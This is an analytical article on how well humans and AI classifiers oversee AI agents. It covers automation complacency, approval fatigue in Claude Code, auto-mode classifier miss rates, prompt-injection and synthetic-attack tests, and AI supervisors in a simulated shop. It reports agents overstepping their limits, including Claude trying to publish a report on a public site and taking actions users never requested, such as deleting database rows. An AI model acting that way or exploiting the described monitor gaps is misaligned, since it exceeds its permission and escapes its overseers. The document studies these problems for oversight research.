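The July 2026 study *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports field data on 802 developers, whose pull requests rose to 2.09 times the baseline. If total review time had stayed the same, each pull request would have received less than half as much attention as before. Yet the merge rate (the share of pull requests that reviewers accept) and the revert rate (the share of accepted changes that someone later undoes) both stayed flat.

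A merge rate is weak evidence of review quality. For example, a team might receive 100 changes a month, 10 of them faulty, and its reviewers might reject five of the faulty ones and, by mistake, five correct ones. If the team receives 209 changes a month the next year, with the same share of faults, and the overworked reviewers reject one in ten without reading any of them, the merge rate is still 90 per cent. But the number of faulty changes merged each month rises from 5 to about 19.

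The revert rate is more informative because it depends on what happens after the review. If reviewers had started approving changes that broke the program, other people would have noticed and undone many of them. A flat revert rate is some evidence against this, but much weaker evidence against a rise in silent defects. A silent defect leads to a revert only if somebody discovers the fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change rather than fix it with a new one. The faulty class timetable from the silent-defect experiment could run for months before anyone complained, and a programmer would then probably correct the line.

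The number of failures can also rise while the rate stays flat. If 2 per cent of accepted changes are undone both before and after the increase, a team that merges twice as many changes and its users have to deal with twice as many failures. Individual reviews could have become better or worse without changing either rate. For example, reviewers might have become less careful while the code improved. To find out, someone would have to review a sample of the accepted changes again, with enough time and without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

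## How a reliable agent leads people to check less

If an agent has merged 40 customer lists correctly, the 41st is probably correct too. The manager reviewing them knows this, so she will tend to spend less time checking it than she spent on the first. Sleep can cure tiredness, but it doesn't change the agent's good record, so she will still have a reason to check less closely the next day.

### Complacency and bias

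Psychologists call it automation complacency when people check an automated system less after it has been reliable. The manager is complacent if she doesn't compare the 41st list with the original files because the last 40 matched. Psychologists also describe automation bias, which is accepting a system's output instead of looking for evidence and using one's own judgement. The manager shows this bias if she reads the list, finds a customer who, as far as she remembers, left last year, and keeps the entry because she assumes the agent had a reason for it.

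Automation bias can lead people to miss events that a system doesn't flag, or to follow its wrong recommendations. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), an experiment with students on a simple flight simulator. Some students had an automated aid that flagged events and recommended actions. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students responded to it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students using it followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, although their instruments contradicted it.

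Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey treat them as overlapping, with attention central to both. Experts and beginners alike showed both effects. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Complacency is easier for an employer to notice, because computer records can show that the manager never opened the original files, but not that she saw a suspicious entry and talked herself out of it.

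### An experiment with automated gauges

The standard demonstration of complacency comes from aviation research. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people carried out a simulated flight on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), also describes what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 participants.

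Participants did three tasks at once. They kept a drifting target in the centre of a window with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised four gauges that the computer was already monitoring. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from its normal position. The computer usually detected and corrected this. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to press the right key.

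For some participants, the computer caught the same number of malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 of the 16 (87.5 per cent) or nine (56.25 per cent). For the others, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next.

Participants soon detected more than 80 per cent of the computer's failures when its reliability varied, but their detection rate stayed low when its reliability was constant. The averages usually quoted from the 1993 article are 82 per cent for varying reliability and 33 per cent for constant reliability. When the gauges were the only task, people detected failures very well under either arrangement. So those who missed failures were able to see them, but had put their attention on the other two tasks, as the instructions had told them to.

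The level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose computer missed seven malfunctions in every block were no better at catching them than people whose computer missed two. The experiment therefore shows that automation with constant reliability makes people inattentive, which is slightly different from the claim it is often cited for. With 24 people in four conditions, only about six worked at each constant level, so Parasuraman and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference.

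In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007), Bailey and Scerbo studied systems that rarely fail. They found that people monitored a system less well as it became more reliable and as the monitoring task became more complex. This is closer to the manager's situation, since she would soon stop using an agent that got only nine of 16 lists right.

An agent may also seem more reliable to the manager than it is. In the gauge experiment, if a participant missed a malfunction, it corrected itself after ten seconds and the participant never learned of it. Silent defects have the same effect. If the agent swaps the dates in two of the 40 lists and the manager misses both, she will think all 40 were good. Complacency can therefore reinforce itself, because a manager who checks less finds fewer errors, which makes the agent look more reliable to her.

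In the last 20 minutes of the gauge experiment, the computer stopped correcting anything. Participants who were used to constant reliability then detected more problems than before, but still fewer than the others, so even a total failure did not fully restore their attention.

### Handing over decisions as well as information

The meta-analysis *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. It ranked systems by degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the system does, from gathering information to carrying out an action. More automation improved performance as long as the system worked, and usually reduced workload. When the system failed, people with more automation did worse, and they also had a poorer grasp of the situation.

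The harm was most likely once a system moved from analysing information to choosing the action. A program that highlights customers with two different contract dates is safer because the manager still has to decide which date is right. An agent that picks a date and sends the email is well past that point.

Onnasch and colleagues summarised the experiments by whether each result was statistically significant, so their summary gives little information about the size of the effects. The pattern may also be weaker among professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that the expected trade-off did not appear among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Those operators work in crews and train regularly for failures, whereas most people who use an AI agent do neither.

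### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if no machine has done the work before them, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects in images somewhat like luggage X-rays. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

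Even experts miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known diagnoses to the ordinary workload of a breast cancer screening service, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half of the cases were cancers, they missed 12 per cent.

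One cause is haste. After a long run of empty images, people press "no" almost automatically and sometimes realise a moment later that they saw something. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants take back their last answer in a search of simple images, the effect largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people often missed rare targets in luggage-like images even when they could correct themselves.

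People also become more reluctant to say "yes" as targets become rarer. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, false alarms fell along with detections, and people could still tell targets from other objects about as well as before. Much of the effect was therefore a change of criterion, like the difference between the suspicious and the careful reader of customer lists. This adjustment is sensible in a way, because if nearly every list is correct, a vague doubt about one is probably unfounded.

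The table applies the 2005 miss rates to 1,000 runs of an agent. It only illustrates the logic, because nobody has measured whether reviewers of agents' work behave like people searching for tools.

| Runs with an error | Errors in 1,000 runs | Miss rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

When an agent improves, each remaining error is harder to find, but fewer errors get through overall. The number that get past the reviewer falls by less than the number the agent makes. From the second row to the third, the agent makes a tenth as many errors, but about a fifth as many get past the reviewer.

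The table is optimistic in one respect, because the tools were no better hidden when they were rare, whereas an improving agent's remaining errors should be subtler as well as rarer. The agent will probably stop leaving out 300 email addresses long before it stops making mistakes that nobody notices. Suppose errors fall from 10 per cent of runs to 2 per cent, but the reviewer finds only a tenth of those that remain because most are silent defects. Of 20 errors in 1,000 runs, 18 then get through, compared with 16 before. These numbers are invented, and detection would have to fall a very long way for a better agent to lead to more undetected errors, but we can't rule that out from the agent's error rate alone.

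### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Few of these experiments tested people on work similar to their usual jobs. In one that did, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters at their usual hourly rates and offered a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications were built from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers.

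The recruiters assessed the first four applications without AI. For the remaining 40, three of the four groups also saw an AI's recommendation. One AI was right about 75 per cent of the time, another was right about 85 per cent of the time, and the third always gave the right answer. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their AI was (for the third, "more than 99%"), and they could test this on eight practice applications with feedback. The results come from the last 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

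The table's figures for each AI are the average of the group without AI plus that AI's estimated effect. The score in the third column runs from 1 to 10 and also reflects the recruiters' confidence, so a confident mistake lowers it more than a hesitant one.

| AI's accuracy | Correct decisions | Score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
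| About 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The evidence is thin for the study's famous finding that people with the better AI did worse, although HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) calls the results "clear and striking". The 75 and 85 per cent groups differed by only one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference in the score is borderline, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on which recruiter characteristics Dell'Acqua adjusted for.

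The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent over 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent AI. But recruiters with the 85 per cent AI were hardly faster than those with no AI, and the two AI groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to see more information. It looks as if the 75 per cent AI made recruiters work harder than usual, perhaps because they had to assess its advice as well as the candidate. These results do not show that the 85 per cent AI made recruiters less attentive.

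Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more basic objection that recruiters using the better AI would have done better to accept all its recommendations, since it was right 85 per cent of the time and they were right 74 per cent of the time. The same was true of the group whose AI was practically never wrong. They overruled about 15 per cent of its recommendations, and nearly all of these decisions were mistakes of the kind called false alarms when discussing reviewers. If a reviewer is less accurate than the system and can't tell which of its outputs are wrong, more checking makes the result worse.

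Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time and effort. The recruiters' instructions differed in their wording as well as their percentages. They said that one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Nobody can tell whether recruiters reacted to the wording or to the percentages.

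The figures on how often recruiters followed the AI are odd too. Recruiters followed the AI that was 75 per cent accurate an estimated 53 per cent of the time. If following the AI means making the decision it recommended, they could only have reached 75.4 per cent correct by overruling about 95 per cent of its wrong recommendations and under a third of its right ones. People who got 72 per cent right on their own could hardly have told good recommendations from bad that well, so the figure probably measures something narrower than agreement.

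The manager knows things about her customers that the agent doesn't, so her checks can improve the result even if the agent matches rows more accurately than she does. The recruiters had little knowledge of this kind, so the experiment is better evidence of how people ration their effort than of how much a well-informed reviewer can contribute.

### When it is reasonable to check less

Dell'Acqua also models this rationing mathematically. A recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation without effort, or put in effort $C$ and be sure of the right decision, which is worth 1. She puts in the effort only if the probability that the AI is wrong is greater than $C$. Every decision is right when the AI is useless, because she always puts in the effort, and when it is perfect, even though she never does. In between, she accepts some recommendations that turn out to be wrong, so a better AI can lead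 to worse decisions.

But the recruiter in this model chooses sensibly, giving up accuracy only when it is worth less to her than the effort it would take. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, raised a similar objection to research on complacency. Someone monitoring several instruments can't look at all of them at once and should look least often at those that seldom fail, so she will miss some failures even on the best possible schedule. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked and find that the person looked less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their complaint that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

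The objection carries weight against the gauge experiment, where participants had two other tasks and were told to concentrate on them. But it doesn't explain why they seem not to have looked more often at gauges with seven uncorrected malfunctions every ten minutes than at gauges with two, as an ideal monitor surely would.

For a single piece of work, the ideal is easier to work out. A check is worth making when

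$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability of an error, $d$ the detection rate, $L$ the loss that finding the error would prevent, and $c$ the cost of the check. In Dell'Acqua's model, $d$ and $L$ are both 1. Dividing by $d \times L$ gives the error rate above which checking pays:

$$p^* = \frac{c}{d \times L}$$

In an illustrative case, a check takes the manager 5 minutes and finds half of the errors, and an undetected error takes her 200 minutes of apologies and repairs. The threshold error rate above which checking saves her time is 5 / (0.5 × 200), or 5 per cent. If the agent gets 2 per cent of the lists wrong, a 5-minute check spares her only 2 minutes of apologies and repairs on average, so she is right to skip it as far as her own time is concerned.

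Now suppose that customers and colleagues also lose 1,800 minutes to an error, which brings the total loss to 2,000. The threshold falls to 5 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 0.5 per cent. With the same agent, a check now takes 5 minutes and saves 20 on average, but the manager still has no selfish reason to make it. Her attention and her judgement of the agent may both be sound. Telling her to be more vigilant doesn't address the problem, which is that other people bear most of the loss.

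The rule leaves out false alarms. If she rejects 7 per cent of correct lists and each rejection wastes 10 minutes, the check takes an average of about 5.7 minutes. More importantly, $L$ includes only what she can still prevent. Once the emails have gone out, finding the error may save very little, however much harm the error has done.

If the reviewer becomes worse at finding errors and catches only a quarter of them, her own threshold for checking rises from 5 to 10 per cent, so checking seems even less worthwhile. By this logic she is right to check less, but an employer who cares about the total loss would do better to give her a more effective way to check.

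### What a clean record proves

The manager needs to know $p$ to use the rule, and people tend to infer it from results so far. Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance discusses, would drop the word "complacency" and ask whether someone failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. The manager has accepted a risk if she skips a check because others will bear the loss, but has failed to see one if she underestimates the agent's error rate.

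A near miss on a British railway in 2015 shows how little experience it can take to create such a belief. A team of track workers walked back from a job without stopping the trains, and nothing happened. After lunch they assumed they could do the same again, and a train nearly hit them. They all agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part.

Forty clean lists are better evidence than one clean walk, but they are still limited evidence. If the agent gets 5 per cent of lists wrong and the manager finds half of the errors, the chance that she finds none in 40 lists is $0.975^{40}$, or 36 per cent. She would need about 120 clean lists to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 5 per cent, because at a higher rate she would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. For the 0.5 per cent threshold that takes everyone's losses into account, she would need about 1,200.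 She would also have to check all of them as carefully as the first, and by then the company may have replaced the agent with a newer version.

### Losing the skill to check

The rule treats the detection rate as fixed, but it can fall over months if people no longer do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, but the operator now gets less practice, so even an experienced operator may lose that skill after a few years of monitoring.

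Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which later operators never had the chance to do. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Mitchell and colleagues think the same irony applies to AI agents.

Some evidence that this can happen quickly comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during bowel examinations. The centres used it for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare how doctors performed without it before and after they had got used to having it.

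In the three months before the AI system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. This was a fall of six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

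This was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have changed. The centres also performed 734 examinations with AI in the second period, so the total rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who had to work faster might have found fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from the earlier ones. Three months is a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise a polyp. The doctors may instead have searched less actively because they were used to a system that pointed out polyps, and that habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

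People who are still learning face a different risk, since they may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. That group finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, they averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent.

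The gap was largest for questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. The programmers without AI had more practice at this because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who left the coding or debugging to it scored below 40 per cent on average, while those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, scored 65 per cent or more. These subgroups were tiny, though, and more able programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also covered only one session of about an hour, so it can't show how far behind the people who used AI would be after a year.

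Neither study followed people who review an agent's finished work. But the manager's best check on the customer lists depends on knowing that the other firm writes the day before the month, which she probably learned by merging lists herself. After two years of letting the agent merge them, she may not think of this when she looks at a list full of November dates. Her successor, who has only ever approved lists, may never have learned it.

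## Approval requests while the agent works

An approval request lets the manager stop the emails just before the agent sends them, when she can inspect most of the work. But this check also depends on her attention, and an agent can make dozens or hundreds of requests in a working day.

### From a proposed action to an answer

An agent acts by writing a tool call, such as a command for the computer to run or an email with its recipients. The software around the agent checks each call against a list of rules before running it. Calls that can't change anything usually run without approval. Claude Code, for example, lets its agent read and search files without asking. For most other calls, the software shows the person the proposed action and waits for an answer.

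The person can typically refuse, allow this one action, or allow all actions of the same kind from then on. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues gave people four choices when an agent requested their data: always share, share this once, refuse this once, and never share. OpenAI's customised versions of ChatGPT offer the first three.

When a user allows all actions of one kind, the agent has a standing permission and stops asking about those actions. A narrow permission, such as one to run a program that tidies the layout of code, removes only unnecessary requests. A broad one can remove nearly all requests. Suppose the agent asks to run the Python program that merges the lists, and the manager allows all Python programs so that it won't ask again. The agent can later send the emails from another Python program without asking her.

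Even when she reads a request carefully, she can catch only some kinds of error. She can refuse when the agent wants to use a colleague's password or put a copy of the lists in a public folder. But a request to send 214 reminders looks the same whether or not the agent swapped day and month when it chose the recipients.

### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

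Many users have also arranged for the agent to skip some or all approval requests. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, the text commands that can control most of a computer. About 5 per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed every program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a standing permission. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point either switched off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, but that figure combines people who switched off all requests with people who clicked the button once. Twenty-five per cent of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off, which is a better guide to how much work goes ahead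 unapproved.

An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad ideas. A manager who reads them all and refuses those 30 approves 97 per cent. A manager who reads nothing and refuses 30 at random also approves 97 per cent, though she will probably stop only one of the bad ones. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges.

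Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of its requests for individual actions, and Anthropic sees this difference as a sign of inattention. The difference does show that users don't agree to everything. But rejecting a plan is often a way to ask for changes, so the two rates could differ even if people read plans and requests equally carefully.

Web browsers had a similar problem earlier. A browser interrupts users with a warning when a site's security certificate looks wrong or the site may contain malicious software, and users can usually click past it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million such warnings in Chrome and Firefox. In both browsers, users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. They clicked through 70 per cent of Chrome's certificate warnings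 but only 33 per cent of Firefox's. Repeated warnings may explain part of this difference, because Firefox could permanently remember a user's exception for a site and Chrome could not.

So people don't ignore every warning, and a warning's design greatly affects whether they heed it. But click-through rates, like approval rates, don't show how many of the clicks or approvals were mistakes.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

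To find out whether people read the requests, researchers have to include one that nobody should approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ever ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the request.

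Anthropic compared the testers with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The table shows how many of the 1,053 commands both stopped, only one stopped, or neither stopped. Anthropic published the totals and the counts for commands that only one stopped, and the other two cells follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
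|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 commands (13.6 per cent) and the classifier stopped 937 (89 per cent). Using both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed.

The comparison lacks false-alarm rates. If the testers refused ordinary requests about as often as Claude Code's users do (3 per cent of the time), their $d'$ was about 0.8, which is poor but better than random clicking. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. Together with a detection rate of 89 per cent, this gives a $d'$ of about 3.9. Both calculations are rough because they combine figures from different samples,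 but the gap is far too wide for a difference in strictness to explain.

Testers also did worse the more requests they had already answered. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue, the habit of granting requests without reading them, grows with the number of requests and could explain this. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked through quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random.

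It's also unclear how well the testers represent developers at work. They had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the commands. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. I would be surprised if developers with their own databases at stake caught only one command in seven, but I can't tell from this study.

### Harm in real sessions and outside tests

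Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

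These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the mode with the lower percentage can still have more harmful sessions overall. If the safety system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions, 6.3 per cent would be about six harmful sessions. If it flagged 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions, 2.4 per cent would be about seven. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions behind its percentages. Users also chose their mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

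The classifier did less well on harder cases. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. Anthropic writes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

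Anthropic is assessing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in letting agents run longer. Two outside organisations have tested auto mode, though their results come from Anthropic's summary. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding runs. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent, counting both the attacks Apollo had shared and those it had withheld.

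Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automatic review in general. Attacks on it succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and about 6 per cent with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer.

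Neither organisation tested people who approve actions by hand, so the claim that the classifier outperforms human approval depends on Anthropic's own two comparisons. The experiment with the testers is much stronger evidence than the other comparison.

### From approving steps to interrupting

Experienced users were already approving fewer actions one by one before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with every action automatically approved in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.

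Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but now let them work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favourably, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled with experience but more than 90 per cent of turns still went uninterrupted.

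The data can't show whether users interrupted when they needed to, because nobody counted the errors that users let pass. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to continue alone. Many of the interruptions therefore had little to do with catching mistakes.

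The length of a turn also matters. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough for anyone to watch, but people probably don't watch a 45-minute turn the same way. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. In Anthropic's data from customers who build their own agents, a human appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones.

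The trend between new and experienced users is real, but it isn't good evidence that experience makes people better overseers. People who reach 750 sessions are unusually keen, and they may give Claude harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have found the setting that changes this.

### Asking only about some actions

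If people read fewer approval requests as they receive more, it makes sense to save the requests for actions that matter, which may be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only about those would rarely interrupt its user.

The difficulty is recognising them. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe how their web-browsing agent does it. Developers label each type of action in advance:

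- Some actions are never irreversible, such as scrolling down a page, and the agent just carries them out.
- Others always count as irreversible, such as uploading a file, and the user has to approve or reject them.
- The rest may be irreversible, and a separate AI model decides whether to ask.

Clicking a button belongs to the last group, because the button might open a menu or buy a plane ticket. Much of the safety therefore depends on the AI model's judgement. The standard benchmark runs with Magentic-UI measured how well the agent completes tasks alone, with all actions approved automatically, so those scores do not measure whether it asks for approval at the right moments.

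Magentic-UI can also ask the user for help, for instance to choose a substitute when a product is sold out. Its instructions tell it to try everything else first. Mozannar and colleagues settled on this wording by trying the system out, because there is no correct answer to learn from about when to interrupt someone. The rule doesn't stop the agent from guessing, and an agent that is willing to guess never gets stuck, so it has no reason to ask. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent often guessed the missing youth price and carried on.

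Claude Code's agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than users interrupt it. It stops most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounts for 35 per cent of its stops, while requests for approval account for 11 per cent. Offering a choice may use the person's time better than asking for approval, since the user often knows something the agent doesn't. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

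Auto mode asks the user only as a last resort. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software returns the decisions to the user. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and Claude asked the user what to do.

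### Letting software learn the user's answers

Another way to reduce requests is to predict the user's answers. Wu and colleagues explored this for access to personal data. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with tools such as a travel booking service. A quarter of the permission questions also requested data that the task didn't need. Participants had separately indicated which data they thought each task required, so the researchers could compare those judgments with the participants' permission decisions.

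| Data | Refused when the participant thought it necessary | Refused when the participant thought it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the task | 11% | 33% |
| Not needed for the task | 22% | 63% |

When participants wrongly believed that the task needed the data, they shared it 78 per cent of the time. They still shared it in over a third of cases when they correctly saw that it was unnecessary. Understanding the task greatly reduced unnecessary sharing but did not prevent it. The scenarios were imaginary, though, so no participant gave away any real data.

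Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1 per cent of the time, but 69 per cent of the decisions in the data were to share, so always predicting "share" would have been right that often. Without any of the user's earlier answers, the model's accuracy was only 66.9 per cent. On its high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but these covered just 26 per cent of requests, and the user would still have to decide the rest.

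A more basic problem is that the model learns people's bad choices along with their good ones. If the manager has been clicking "yes" without reading, an assistant trained on her answers will do the same thing faster. Wu and colleagues tested the model only on firm answers, "always" and "never", so the experiment leaves out cases where people wanted to decide again next time.

### AI supervisors before irreversible actions

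A manager can't tell from a permission check that the agent is about to email the wrong customers. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether an AI supervisor can catch this kind of mistake. They built a simulated online shop in which agents paid compensation for late deliveries, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy next to the current one.

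A supervisor model followed each recorded run. Before every refund, cancellation, email or stock change, and before the agent declared the task finished, the supervisor saw the pending action and could allow it or replace it. It could intervene only once per run, and it didn't know whether the run would fail.

Canale and Soulis then measured whether the intervention had helped. They restored the shop to the moment of the intervention and let the same agent continue five times after the replacement action and five times after its own original action. The intervention's score was the difference between the two success rates, so four successes after the replacement and one after the original gave 60 points. Agents sometimes recover without help, and this comparison avoids crediting the supervisor for those recoveries.

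| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs (of 62) | Average gain in success on failing runs | False alarms in good runs (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 points | 3 |

Most of these supervisors have excellent detection and false-alarm rates, but even the best raised the success rate on failing runs by less than half. Besides detecting that something is wrong, a supervisor has to choose the right moment and the right correction.

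GPT-6.1 Sol shows the difference most clearly. When it saw a whole run afterwards and knew the run had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points, among the best results. When it supervised the same runs live, its corrections gained 30.6 points. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. The other three models that did both jobs showed no significant difference, so the gap may be specific to this model. Still, anyone choosing a supervisor should test it live rather than rely on how well it explains past failures.

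Most of the good runs came from different agents than the failing runs, so a supervisor could in principle have flagged runs by recognising a weak agent's style. Canale and Soulis checked for this and found fewer false alarms on the weaker agents' good runs than on the strongest agent's, the opposite of what you would expect if supervisors were relying on style. The bigger limitation is that they tested only one simulated shop, with small models as the agents and no human supervisors for comparison.

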